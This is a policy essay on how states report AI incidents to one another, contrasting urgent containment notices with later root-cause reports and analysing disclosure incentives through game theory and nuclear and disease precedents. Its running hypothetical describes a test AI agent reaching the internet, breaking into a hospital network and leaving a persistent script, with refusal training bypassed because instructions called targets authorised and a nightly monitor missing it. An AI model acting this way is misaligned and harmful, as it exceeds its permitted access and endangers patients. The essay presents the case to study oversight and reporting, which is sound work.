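# Containment-oriented and learning-oriented incident reporting between states, and the incentives behind each

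## The two kinds of incident report

Incident reporting is the practice of telling others about events that caused harm or came close to it. When the event involves an artificial intelligence (AI) system, a company might report it to its regulator, for example, or one government might report it to another. Aviation, nuclear power and public health have had reporting systems for decades. Incident reporting is newer for AI, and much of the writing on it concerns what companies should tell their own governments.

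Incident reports between states can serve two purposes. A containment report is a prompt notice about a particular incident, which one state sends so that another can stop or limit harm that is under way or imminent. A learning report explains how and why an incident happened, so that others can avoid the same failure. The sending state is the one that holds the information, and the receiving state is the one that would hear of it.

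### One incident, two reports

Suppose a company in state A is testing an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The agent's task is to break into a practice network, but a setup mistake lets it reach the open internet, and it breaks into the network of a hospital in state B instead. This case is invented but plausible. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports a real break-in at an Australian government site.

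The company notices the next morning, stops the agent and tells its own government. That does not end the incident. The agent has created an administrator account on the hospital's servers and left behind a script that still opens an outside connection every hour. State A's cybersecurity agency sends state B a notice the same day. It is about a page long and contains:

- the affected systems: the hospital's remote-access gateway and two servers that hold laboratory results, with the hours during which the agent was inside
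- the signs of intrusion: the internet addresses that the agent used, the name of the account and the location of the script
- what the company does not yet know, chiefly whether the agent copied any patient records
- whom to call: the engineer who has the logs, and the night desk at state A's agency

The hospital can use this page to delete the account, remove the script and change its passwords. Nobody knows yet why the agent attacked a hospital, and the notice does not explain it. The hospital's technicians do not need to know why, and they could do nearly all of their work without learning that the intruder was an AI.

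Three months later the company has finished its investigation, and state A circulates a report on the causes. An engineer had opened a route to the internet so that the agent could download software, and forgotten to close it. The task description identified the practice network only by name, and the hospital's network had a similar name. Two safeguards failed. The agent's training to refuse attacks on real systems had no effect, because its instructions described every target as authorised. The monitoring software processed the connection logs only once a night. The remedy is a fixed list of permitted addresses, which the agent cannot change, and a monitor that cuts off stray connections at once.

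By then the hospital has already cleaned its servers. The later report is for other companies that test agents and the governments that oversee them, and it would be just as useful to them without the hospital's name. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes a draft of the EU's code of practice for AI developers, under which companies would give authorities a similar report, with a root cause analysis and the chain of events as far as they can reconstruct it. Companies would owe that duty to a regulator. An interstate duty, which requires one government to inform another government or an international body, is separate, and a state can have the first without the second.

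### Incidents, near misses and failure modes

There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses the word for any event that caused harm or could have done so, and that broad sense suits the subject best. Official definitions often leave out near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" and the definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, are both based on harm that has already happened.

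This choice matters more for learning than for containment. If the monitor had cut the agent off at the hospital's login page, State B would have had nothing to contain, but the open route and the ambiguous target name would have been just as instructive. A rule that applies only after someone has been harmed would miss that lesson.

An incident that could still cause harm differs from one in which harm was narrowly avoided. If a thief copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, nobody may be hurt that day, but harm could still follow, so a warning is urgent. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) includes such theft in a short list of events that should trigger international escalation before anyone confirms harm. The list also includes AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a developer's loss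 of control over a system.

A failure mode is a particular way in which a system goes wrong, which may recur in other systems. Testing an agent with an open route to the internet and a target identified only by name is a failure mode, and the hospital break-in is one occurrence of it. Gomez and colleagues test for occurrences and failure modes separately. One of their eight criteria is whether containment requires international coordination, and another is whether a near miss has revealed a failure mode that affects other systems or jurisdictions. They then sort every incident into one of three outcomes, "escalate", "alert" or "discard", which fits the hospital case less well. The break-in would probably count as a loss of control and go straight to "escalate", whereas the test about failure modes picks out incidents that fall short of that. Because the break-in calls for both a warning and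 a lesson, it makes more sense to classify the reports than the incident.

### Four questions for classifying a report

| Question | First-day notice | Report after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Can the recipient act on this particular incident? | Yes: the hospital can remove the account and the script | No: the incident is over |
| Does the value fall within hours or days? | Yes: the script is still running | No: the lesson holds for as long as companies run such tests |
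| Does the content concern the event or its causes? | The event | The causes |
| Is the recipient a named affected party or anyone at all? | State B and its hospital | Anyone who tests agents or oversees the tests |

In the hospital case the answers are consistent with one another, but in practice many reports mix the two kinds. For example, a warning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a popular tool for building agents resembles a containment report because it is urgent and its recipients can act on it. But like a learning report, it describes the flaw itself and is meant for everyone who uses the tool.

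When the answers conflict, the first question should count most. Suppose state A had written only that one of its companies' agents might have entered a network somewhere in state B. The notice would be fast, concern an event and go to a named recipient, but state B could do almost nothing with it. Gomez and Machado make the related point, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, that thresholds for escalation work only if it is clear who has which data at each point.

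Other mixtures are deliberate, such as staged reporting, which consists of a short early notice, updates, and a final report on causes. The European Commission's template is an example. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it has a couple of open questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves definitive root causes to the final report. The OECD's framework instead has detailed categories of cause from the outset. Sidhu and colleagues find no consensus on what incident reports are for. Some people want enough information to analyse causes, while others want only a flag that an event deserves investigation.

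The closest published parallel to the hospital's two reports is a proposal for use inside one country. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) would have AI companies notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency can coordinate emergency containment. The agency would then investigate the cause, with access to the AI system and its documentation, and could require all relevant companies to improve their safeguards. Much of the proposal's strength comes from giving one agency charge of both stages and legal power over everyone involved. State B has no such power over a company in state A, so after receiving the first-day notice it can request the report on causes but cannot require it.

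### The Frontier Model Forum's three categories

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, divides the field differently. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives each of the three terms in its title a separate purpose. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments, for collective learning and prevention. Incident reporting is formal notice to an authority within a set period after a qualifying event, for oversight. Incident response is the real-time work of containing an incident and repairing the damage.

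Neither of the hospital's reports fits neatly into one of these categories. The first-day notice serves incident response, but the Forum treats response mainly as work that the developer's own teams lead, and a message between two governments has no obvious place in it. The later report serves information sharing, but a specific incident triggers it, which in the Forum's scheme is the distinguishing feature of incident reporting. The comparison is still useful because it shows that oversight is a separate purpose. A regulator can receive a form on time and file it without warning any hospital or helping any other company learn from the incident.

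Wei and Heim also treat accountability as a separate goal from learning, and find that few systems serve both because the two tend to require opposite designs. A voluntary channel to a regulator will produce few lessons if the people who might use it expect a fine. Wei and Heim do not include containment among their policy goals.

The Frontier Model Forum concludes that early deadlines should not require a finished root cause analysis, since companies would then either submit unreliable reports or face an unrealistic burden. This is a good reason not to ask about cause in the first-day notice. The Forum also concludes that near misses mostly belong in voluntary channels, because overly broad mandatory triggers could obscure important signals and discourage companies from sharing early warnings.

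The second conclusion deserves more suspicion because the Forum speaks for companies that mandatory rules would bind. Two days later, the Forum said in slides for a US government workshop that it has no involvement in mandatory incident reporting. Gomez and colleagues conclude the opposite, observing that developers see most of the early signs of trouble and have the least institutional incentive to report them. The Forum's worry about volume is fair for minor anomalies, but much less convincing for an agent that got as far as a hospital's login page, because the only people who know about it are those whom a report would embarrass.

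### Collaboration and coordination

Whether states send either kind of report depends on what they stand to gain and lose. In *Coordination and collaboration*, the political scientist Arthur Stein (1982) drew a distinction that helps to show what sort of agreement could change their behaviour. He started from self-interested states with no authority above them and looked for situations in which they would still prefer to decide jointly.

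In a collaboration problem, each side gains by defecting (abandoning the joint effort) whatever the other side does, but both end up worse off if both defect than if both cooperate. This is the prisoners' dilemma. *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), the book in which Stein reprinted the article, uses a common pasture as one illustration. Each herder would most like to graze freely while the others hold back. The next best outcome is that everyone holds back, then that everyone overgrazes, and the worst is to hold back alone. So everyone overgrazes. An agreement to prevent this has to define cheating and give each side a way to detect it, which is why arms control treaties have such elaborate verification provisions.

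A coordination problem is easier to solve. The sides want to avoid the same bad outcome and need only settle on one arrangement, such as driving on the right. This needs little policing, because a driver who switches to the left is immediately in danger. Stein calls such arrangements self-enforcing. They can still be unfair. Two drivers who meet at a crossroads both want to avoid a crash, but each wants to go first. Giving priority to the car on the right lets everyone have a turn, while giving priority to Cadillacs over Volkswagens makes the Volkswagen driver wait every time.

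If state A wants the hospital to be safe, a containment report raises mostly coordination problems. The two governments have to agree on which office answers at night, how it can tell a genuine notice from a fake, and what counts as severe. A sending state that ignores the agreed format defeats its own purpose. Each government may prefer its own severity scale, but either scale is better than none.

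All this assumes that state A wants to send the notice. Reporting can bring it trade or travel bans, blame, liability or exposed secrets. If state A would lose more than it gains by warning its neighbour, a better format will not help. Where either state might have the next accident, the two may face a collaboration problem, in which both prefer that each warns the other but each is tempted to hide its own failures. The outlook is worse where all the AI companies are in state A. Stein observes that no joint arrangement arises when one side already has the outcome it likes best and only the other has a grievance.

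Learning reports lean towards collaboration from the start. A published report on causes is a public good, because one reader's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can easily shut others out. A company in state C can use state A's report to fix its own tests even if state C has never published anything. State C is then free-riding, and if every government counts on doing the same, few reports will appear. Stein treats this as a prisoners' dilemma only under certain conditions, and notes that some scholars model the supply of public goods as a different game. States can also restrict a report to those who contribute. The report is then a club good, which members can share without using it up but can withhold from everyone else. The Forum's members share information among themselves in roughly this way.

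States willing to share incident reports would still have to coordinate how they define, classify and record AI incidents. Sidhu and colleagues found that existing frameworks differ on all three. Two governments could therefore publish everything they have and still be unable to tell how often the same failure mode had occurred in both countries.

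## Why a containment report matters to its recipient, and why a sender may stay silent

The value of the first-day notice to state B depends on the chance that the harm arrives, the loss if it does, the share of that loss that a warning averts, and the cost of responding:

> stake = chance of harm × loss × share averted − cost of responding

Suppose criminals have a one-in-five chance of finding the connection that the AI agent left open on the hospital's servers and using it to shut the hospital down, which would cost state B $500 million. A warning on the first day would avert 60% of the expected loss, and acting on it would cost $10 million. In millions of dollars, state B's stake in the warning is 0.2 × 500 × 0.6 − 10 = 50. The numbers in all of this section's worked examples are illustrative.

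A warning is worth acting on only if the expected loss averted exceeds the cost of responding. If the chance of harm were only 3%, acting on the warning would avert an expected loss of 9 at a cost of 10, so state B would do better to ignore it. A government that receives many such warnings has good reason to stop reading them.

The share averted also falls as time passes. If it halves every three days, most of the stake is gone within a week:

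| Notice arrives after | Share averted | Expected loss averted | State B's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 60% | 60 | 50 |
| 3 days | 30% | 30 | 20 |
| 6 days | 15% | 15 | 5 |
| 9 days | 7.5% | 7.5 | −2.5 |

The stake reaches zero after a little under eight days. Real harms need not follow such a smooth curve. An emerging bird flu pandemic, for example, may set something closer to a deadline for reporting. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, cite modelling studies which suggest that governments could contain one if they heard of human-to-human transmission within three weeks of the first case.

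Under either pattern, state B cannot rely on the news. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 75 self-driving car incidents from a public database that draws on media reports, and found a mean reporting delay of 170 days.

### What the sender loses

State A gets none of the 50 and bears a disclosure cost, meaning whatever it loses by reporting. If that cost is 10, sending the notice leaves the two states together 40 better off but state A 10 worse off. A government that considers only its own interests will stay silent, however large the hospital's stake.

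A state can lose far more from disclosing an incident than from the incident itself. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its South American neighbours immediately banned its food products. Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than it lost in health and productivity from the epidemic, according to *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007).

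The people who decide whether to report may also have more to lose than their country does. The National Research Council's *Incentives for Disease Surveillance, Reporting, and Response* (2009) describes officials who suppress reports of illness because they fear for their careers. Rivals can also benefit from each other's ignorance. In *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (2016), Naghizadeh and Liu model companies that share information about cyberattacks. They point out that a company might keep a defence to itself, hoping that an attack on a competitor will send customers its way. Two states competing over AI could be tempted to do the same.

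But both states can reduce what state A loses by disclosing. State A can send the notice to one agency instead of publishing it, and state B can promise in advance not to respond with a ban. The first-day notice also reveals little, because the hospital needs neither the agent's design nor an account of the engineer's mistake. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting systems may work better when they include safe harbours, which protect those who report from some penalties. That advice concerns companies reporting to a government, but a promise between governments could have a similar effect.

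Sending a misleading report is a worse way for a state to limit what it loses by reporting. The National Research Council gives the example of Thailand, which first reported an outbreak of H5N1 bird flu as avian cholera. State A could similarly report "unusual traffic" from one of its networks. It would then have technically warned state B, but the hospital would probably do nothing.

### Payment and help

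The simplest remedy is for state B to compensate state A for the warning. Money, technical help or a concession on another matter would leave both states better off if it is worth more than 10 and less than 50. After three days, it must be worth between 10 and 20. Before the end of the fifth day, state B's stake falls below what state A loses by disclosing, and no bargain is possible.

This leaves little time to negotiate. A more awkward problem is that state B does not know there is anything to buy. State A would have to announce that it has valuable information about a danger to state B and then name a price, which looks a lot like extortion. So the two states would need to agree on terms before any incident happens.

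A standing payment for each warning rewards false alarms and could weaken the incentive to be careful. Resources' *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* (2009) raises the related concern that countries with good access to disease outbreak control take fewer preventive measures. Help in kind is safer than cash if it is useful only to a state with a real incident. For example, a government that has invented an outbreak has little use for a shipment of vaccine.

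### Reciprocity between two states

State A might also warn state B so that B will warn A later. Suppose that in each period, each state has a 0.1 probability of an incident that threatens the other. Each warning raises its recipient's payoff by 50 and lowers its sender's by 10. The two states warn each other until one conceals an incident, after which neither warns the other again.

In an average period, a state expects to gain 0.1 × 50 = 5 from the other's warnings and to lose 0.1 × 10 = 1 by sending its own. Cooperation is therefore worth 4 per period. What this is worth today depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a state puts on the next period relative to the present one. A gain of 4 in every future period has a present value of δ/(1−δ) × 4. A state that has an incident today saves 10 by concealing it and gives up that whole stream, so it will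 report if

> δ/(1−δ) × 0.1 × (50 − 10) ≥ 10

This holds when δ is at least 0.714, meaning that a state values a dollar in the next period at about 71 cents or more today. That is not very demanding if a period is a year and the same people expect to be in charge, but a minister who will leave office by spring may care much less about next year's warnings.

The calculation assumes that the other state always detects concealment. If it detects only half of concealments, the expected punishment is half as large and δ must be at least 0.833. If it detects one in ten, δ must be at least about 0.96. Mutual silence is also just as stable as cooperation, because neither state gains by reporting if each expects the other to conceal.

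Concealment is hard to notice because silence usually means that nothing happened. With these probabilities, neither state has an incident in 81% of periods. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell (2013), in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships*, study a game with much the same difficulty. In each period, at most one of two players receives some money, which grows on average if it is passed to the other player. Only the recipient knows it arrived. If no money is passed, the other player cannot tell whether its partner kept the money or had none to give.

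One solution in the game is to punish both players, with some probability, whenever a period passes without a gift. This can work very well if such periods are rare, but it does badly when they are common. Most periods would pass without an incident, so the two governments would mostly be punishing each other when there had been nothing to report.

Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell's other solution is to keep a loose account of favours. A player who does a favour is then owed a larger one than it owes, and this advantage shrinks with each period without a favour, which encourages the player to give again when it can. This works without anyone having to prove concealment. In incident reporting, state B would owe state A something for the hospital warning, but the debt would shrink over time if no further warnings followed. The players do not reach the best possible total payoff this way, but they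 do better than they would by ignoring each other.

Naghizadeh and Liu instead try to make concealment easier to detect. In a single round of their game, no company shares anything, because a company loses more than it gains by disclosing. When the game is repeated, sufficiently patient companies can sustain sharing if a rating system publicly signals, even imperfectly, how honest each company's reports are. Without a rating system, the companies can tell one another whom they suspect. States could use either method through an international body, though a rating that a powerful member can dispute or suppress would be less effective than the one in the model.

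### When only one state has incidents to report

Reciprocity breaks down if all the AI companies are in state A. State A still loses an average of 1 per period by sending warnings, and state B never has any to send back, so cooperation is worth −1 per period to state A. No amount of patience helps, because a more patient government gives more weight to the future losses.

Even partial asymmetry weakens the incentive to report for the state with more incidents. If state A has incidents with probability 0.1 and state B with probability 0.05, state A's average gain falls from 4 to 1.5, and the discount factor it needs to keep reporting rises to 0.87. If state B's probability is only 0.02, state A's average gain is zero.

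A scheme that Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell credit to a paper by Möbius illustrates the failure. Each player starts with the same number of chips and gives the other one chip for each favour received. A player with no chips left gets no more favours. With three chips each, state B would hand over its last chip for the third warning and hear nothing about the fourth incident.

States in this position have to bring in another issue. Mitchell and Keilbach (2001), in *Situation Structure and Institutional Design*, find that states that harm each other tend to build narrow institutions that rely on reciprocity within the one issue. When an upstream state harms a downstream one, states tend to broaden the institution by linking the problem to other issues. For state B, that could mean offering access to its market or threatening to withdraw it.

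This matters a good deal for AI, because frontier developers are concentrated in a few countries and most governments are downstream of them. Those governments could warn state A about how AI systems fail in use on their territory. Such warnings might be useful to state A, but probably not enough to make the exchange equal.

### Punishment, discovery and harm that returns home

State B could threaten to punish concealment. If state B would discover a concealment half the time, the penalty has to be a loss of at least 20 for state A to outweigh a loss of 10 from disclosing. The threat must also be believable. A small country that depends on state A's AI services might hurt itself more than state A by cutting them off, and state A would know this.

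The penalty for silence must also be additional to anything a state suffers for reporting honestly. If state B bans the company's products whenever it learns of an incident, however it learns, reporting guarantees the ban, while staying silent might avoid it. The ban would then discourage the reports that state B wants.

The risk of discovery can lead the sender to report even if nobody imposes a formal penalty. Suppose that exposure by journalists or by the hospital's own technicians would mean a loss of 15 for state A, because the cover-up adds to the embarrassment. The expected loss from silence is then 15 times the chance of exposure, and reporting is the better choice once that chance exceeds two-thirds. Even late exposure can have this effect. An article published six months later cannot help the hospital, but the prospect of it could have persuaded state A to send the notice on the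 first day.

Finally, a sender may have reason to report if the harm could spread back to it. If there were a 5% chance that the criminals would use the hospital's systems to attack targets in state A, causing the same loss of 500, and state B's prompt response averted 60% of that loss, the notice would save state A an expected 15. This is more than the disclosure cost, so state A would report for its own sake. Contagious harms such as viruses and self-spreading malware give a sender this kind of motive, though a break-in at one foreign hospital normally gives it very little.

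### Malani and Laxminarayan's model of outbreak reporting

Malani and Laxminarayan's model combines several of these forces. A country invests in disease surveillance and, if it detects a small outbreak, decides whether to tell the World Health Organization (WHO). If it reports the outbreak, the WHO sends medical aid, which makes a full epidemic less likely, and trading partners impose sanctions to keep the disease out. If it stays silent, it receives no aid and faces no sanctions.

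The country reports if the sanctions cost it less than the aid saves it:

> cost of sanctions ≤ (chance of epidemic without aid − chance with aid) × loss at home

Suppose an epidemic would cost the country 100, and aid cuts the chance of one from 0.3 to 0.15. Aid is then worth 15. The country will report if sanctions cost it 10 and keep quiet if they cost it 20. Losses in other countries do not affect its decision, even if they are many times larger.

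More generous aid would help, but in the model the WHO cannot use aid as a bargaining tool. Once a country has reported, the WHO wants to contain the outbreak and will send whatever aid that requires, so a threat to withhold it is not credible. Funding surveillance does not guarantee a report either, because the country decides whether to report after surveillance has detected the outbreak. According to the National Research Council, sanctions often cost a country orders of magnitude more than the medical help is worth.

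Malani and Laxminarayan also find, more surprisingly, that sanctions against countries that have reported nothing encourage reporting, because a silent country already bears some of the harm. Vietnam imposed such pre-emptive sanctions in 2005, when it banned poultry imports from 16 countries as a precaution against bird flu. In the example above, suppose sanctions after a report cost the country 20, but it would lose 8 to precautionary bans even if it stayed silent. Reporting then costs it only an extra 12, which is less than the 15 it gains from aid.

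Better diagnostic tests can discourage a country from reporting an outbreak. When a positive result becomes more reliable, trading partners react more harshly to a report and worry less about a country that has not made one. If sanctions rise from 20 to 25 for a country that reports and fall from 8 to 3 for one that does not, reporting adds 22 to the sanctions instead of 12, and the country in this example stays silent. In their 2007 draft, Malani and Laxminarayan stress that better testing can have this result but need not. The published version, *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (2011), keeps the finding and adds that informal surveillance, such as monitoring rumours, is less likely to discourage disclosure.

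The draft also argues that if WHO inspections could credibly show how likely a country is to have an outbreak, the safest countries would invite inspectors to escape the pre-emptive sanctions. Trading partners would then consider the remaining countries riskier, and the safest of those would invite inspectors too. Under certain conditions, this continues until only the riskiest country has not invited them.

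Some evidence suggests that governments respond to these incentives. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani studied meningitis reports to the WHO from 54 African countries. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, which gave countries that sent pilgrims a reason to hide cases. Relative to the earlier trend, an additional 5% of countries stopped reporting any cases each year. From 1996 an international group supplied subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic, and the trend reversed, with about 6% more countries reporting each year.

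The effect of the vaccine supply is the more convincing of the two. It holds up in a comparison with measles reports, which neither policy should have affected, while the effect of the Saudi rules becomes weaker and only marginally significant. The new programme also introduced a standard method of reporting, which could explain part of the rise. But that should have mattered most in the "meningitis belt", the countries with a long history of outbreaks, and the rise was larger outside it. The earlier fall was also larger outside the belt, which makes sense if concealment depends on the chance of being found out, since a country with a record of large epidemics could hardly claim to have none.

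The study counts whether a country reported any cases in a year, which is a poor measure of whether a warning arrived in time for containment. *Concealing Disease* uses more relevant data, on how promptly states reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014, and finds that unwillingness as well as inability caused delays.

Vaccine is valuable to a government that cannot easily buy its own. A state that is home to leading AI companies probably needs little technical help from the countries it might warn, so aid is likely to be a weaker incentive to report AI incidents than it was to report meningitis. Making disclosure less damaging to the sender looks more promising.

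### The objection that warnings are public goods

The argument so far treats a warning as a matter between a sender and a recipient, but many writers on disease surveillance see surveillance as a global public good. De Vries, Koopmans and colleagues class it as one in *The economics of improving global infectious disease surveillance*, and Michaud uses the same idea to explain why surveillance and response are weak. If a warning helps every state at risk, each can leave the others to reward the sender, and containment reports would face the same free-riding as learning reports.

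The objection mostly fails for the hospital notice. The notice gives the location of a script on one hospital's servers, which is of no use to state C. State B gets nearly all the benefit within days and can tell that it is the beneficiary. It has no reason to wait for another state to cover state A's disclosure cost, because no other state will. If the same benefit of 50 were spread evenly over fifty states, none of them would pay 10 alone.

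De Vries and colleagues and Michaud also discuss surveillance as a whole, including laboratories, trained staff and shared data. These standing arrangements serve everyone. The AI equivalent would be a common reporting format or an international contact list that somebody has to keep up to date. A state could reasonably free-ride on the contact list and still place a high value on the one notice that concerns its own hospital.

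The objection is much stronger for harms that spread widely, such as the fallout from Chernobyl or a new virus. Stolen model weights that anyone could download might be similar. Malani and Laxminarayan treat trading partners as a dispersed group that cannot coordinate, and say that free-riding discourages advance payments.

Even then, a state may be willing to fund a public good alone. If three states each had a stake of 50 in the same warning, any one of them would gain by covering the full disclosure cost of 10, and the other two would benefit without contributing. But each may wait for another to cover it. By the sixth day, each state's stake would have fallen to 5, so none would be willing to cover the full cost alone.

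## How early-warning duties have worked for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

Governments already have duties to warn one another early about nuclear accidents and dangerous disease outbreaks. Both duties took their present form after a government kept quiet about a disaster, so they are a useful test of whether a rule can change how a state with a disaster to report behaves.

### Chernobyl

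The accident at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine began at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986, as Malone recounts in *The Chernobyl Accident*. Winds carried the fallout north-west, and on Monday morning it set off radiation alarms at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. Swedish engineers soon worked out that their own reactors were not the source. Officials in Moscow at first did not confirm the accident to Swedish diplomats. That evening, about 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, did not speak publicly about the accident until 14 May.

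The authorities knew of the danger during the delay, since they had begun evacuating the nearby town of Pripyat on Sunday afternoon. A warning that day would have let other governments keep dairy cows off contaminated grass and hand out iodine, which protects the thyroid best if people take it before exposure or within a few hours. Poland began distributing iodine on 29 April, after its own instruments had detected the fallout, and eventually gave it to more than ten million children.

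The Soviet Union's silence about Chernobyl went against its own interests. Instruments detect fallout in every country it crosses, so discovery was almost certain, and Soviet citizens bore the worst of the harm. Officials more plausibly kept quiet because they feared for their careers and habitually treated secrecy as the safe choice than because the government had calmly weighed what it would lose by disclosing. A treaty can help with that problem, because an official with a legal duty to notify other countries does not have to decide whether notifying them is wise.

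The causes took much longer to emerge. Malone notes that the world did not know the precise sequence of events for months. Soviet experts gave a detailed account in late August at a Vienna meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body.

### The 1986 notification convention

Governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. It came into force on 27 October. Only three states had to consent first, and Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway did so on the day it was adopted. The OECD NEA's page on the convention lists 136 parties, including a few organisations such as the WHO.

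This is very fast for a treaty. The drafters could borrow from voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published in 1985, and governments had just seen at Chernobyl how another state's silence could harm them. The duty was also easy to accept, because most countries with reactors could imagine either sending or receiving a warning, and a warning would reveal few secrets.

The duty applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that could matter for another state's radiological safety. The state where the accident happened must then notify the IAEA and every state that is or may be physically affected "forthwith", either directly or through the agency. It must also promptly supply whatever it knows about:

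- the time, place and nature of the accident, and the facility involved
- the quantity and make-up of the release, and its likely behaviour over time
- the weather and water conditions that will carry it
- the results of monitoring, and the protective measures taken or planned outside the site

Updates must follow at suitable intervals. Each state must keep a contact point available at all times, and must answer affected states' questions promptly where it reasonably can.

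This reporting duty is almost entirely containment-oriented. States must report causes only where they are relevant to the cross-border release, so a government could comply fully without explaining why its operators had switched off a safety system. The duty does not cover near misses.

The convention also gives the sending state considerable discretion. It does not define "forthwith" in hours, and the sending state makes the initial judgement of whether a release could matter to its neighbours. The list of covered facilities and activities omits nuclear weapons. States "may" notify others of accidents outside the list, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have said they would. A dispute can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any state can opt out of both when it joins. The convention also does not limit how countries respond to a warning. In May 1986 the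 European Community suspended imports of fresh food from much of Eastern Europe, and it could lawfully do the same after a prompt and honest notice.

Early warning depends heavily on the judgement of the state that must send it, as an episode in 2017 showed. Monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and the readings pointed to a source in the southern Urals. Russia denied that any of its facilities was responsible, and no other government accepted responsibility. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger anyone, so the duty to notify may never have applied. But the countries under the cloud would have wanted notice at the outset, before they could know the levels were harmless.

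### SARS and the International Health Regulations

The concealment of SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease, led to stronger early-warning duties for disease outbreaks, as Chernobyl had for nuclear accidents. *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) gives the chronology. On 27 November 2002, a system that scans online news alerted the WHO to a possible influenza outbreak in southern China. The Chinese government dismissed the WHO's request for more information. It confirmed an outbreak only after a second request on 10 February 2003, and said the situation was under control. Hospital staff then began to fall ill in Hong Kong, Singapore and Hanoi, and the WHO issued its first global alert on 12 March.

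China's silence had not broken the reporting rules. The International Health Regulations then in force, which dated from 1951 under an earlier name, required governments to notify the WHO only of cholera, plague and yellow fever. The WHO also had no authority to warn its members about an outbreak that the affected state would not confirm.

Governments voted in 1995 to revise the International Health Regulations. According to *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions*, a briefing note, the revision was meant to increase reporting by affected countries and reduce unwarranted restrictions by others. It made little progress until SARS made it urgent. Negotiations began in 2004 and finished in May 2005, and the revised rules took effect in June 2007.

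Under Article 6 of the new Regulations, a government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may constitute a "public health emergency of international concern". The assessment consists of four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

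Two positive answers trigger the duty to report, whatever the disease. A few diseases, including SARS and smallpox, trigger it automatically. The last question turns a government's main reason for keeping quiet into a reason for reporting. However, the 24 hours start only when the assessment ends, so a government can delay reporting by prolonging the assessment.

An outbreak notice goes only to the WHO, whereas a nuclear notice also goes to the states at risk. Under Article 11, the WHO normally does not share a notification with other governments until it has a particular reason to, such as confirmed spread across borders. This reduces what the reporting government loses by reporting, but delays countries that might want to act. The government must follow its notice with case numbers, laboratory results and the source of the risk, if it knows them. As with the nuclear convention, this information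 is meant to help control the event, not to explain why the hospital or laboratory failed.

In return for reporting, countries get some protection under Article 43 of the International Health Regulations, which limits the restrictions other states may impose on them. States may go beyond the WHO's recommendations only if their measures restrict international traffic no more than reasonable alternatives would, and they must base those measures on scientific principles and the available evidence. A state that significantly interferes with traffic, for instance by refusing entry to travellers, must tell the WHO within 48 hours and give its reasons. The WHO can ask the state to reconsider but cannot compel it to, and the reporting country has no right to compensation.

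### The Omicron travel bans

Article 43 was tested most clearly in November 2021. Scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified a heavily mutated variant of the COVID-19 virus, later named Omicron, and South Africa reported it to the WHO on 24 November. Within two days, the United Kingdom had suspended flights from six southern African countries and EU governments had agreed to restrict travel from seven. The United States barred most travellers from eight countries from 29 November. The WHO advised against blanket travel bans.

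Belgium, Hong Kong and Israel had also confirmed cases by 26 November, but the American ban covered none of them. Dutch laboratories later found the variant in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa reported it. South Africa's foreign ministry called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". The United Kingdom took all the southern African countries off its list in mid-December, and the United States lifted its ban on 31 December.

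Article 43 failed to reduce what states stand to lose by disclosing an outbreak. The governments that imposed bans had a reason, since nobody yet knew how severe the variant was and even a short delay could allow more time for booster vaccinations. But governments can give that reason at the start of almost every outbreak, which is when a promise of restraint has to hold if it is to encourage reporting.

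South Africa reported the variant anyway. Its scientists shared the sequences with researchers around the world, so the government could hardly have kept the variant secret. One episode is not enough to tell whether other governments have since become slower to report.

### How long outbreaks take to become public

The best-known measurements of reporting speed come from a 2010 study by Chan and colleagues of 281 outbreaks verified by the WHO. The median outbreak took 23 days to discover and 32 days to become public. One of the researchers, writing in MDedge's *Widespread infection outbreaks pose biggest detection challenge*, put the median time to discovery at 30 days in 1996 and 14 days in 2008. The same researcher warned of a lack of evidence that faster detection improves outcomes, and state B's stake in a warning depends on that improvement.

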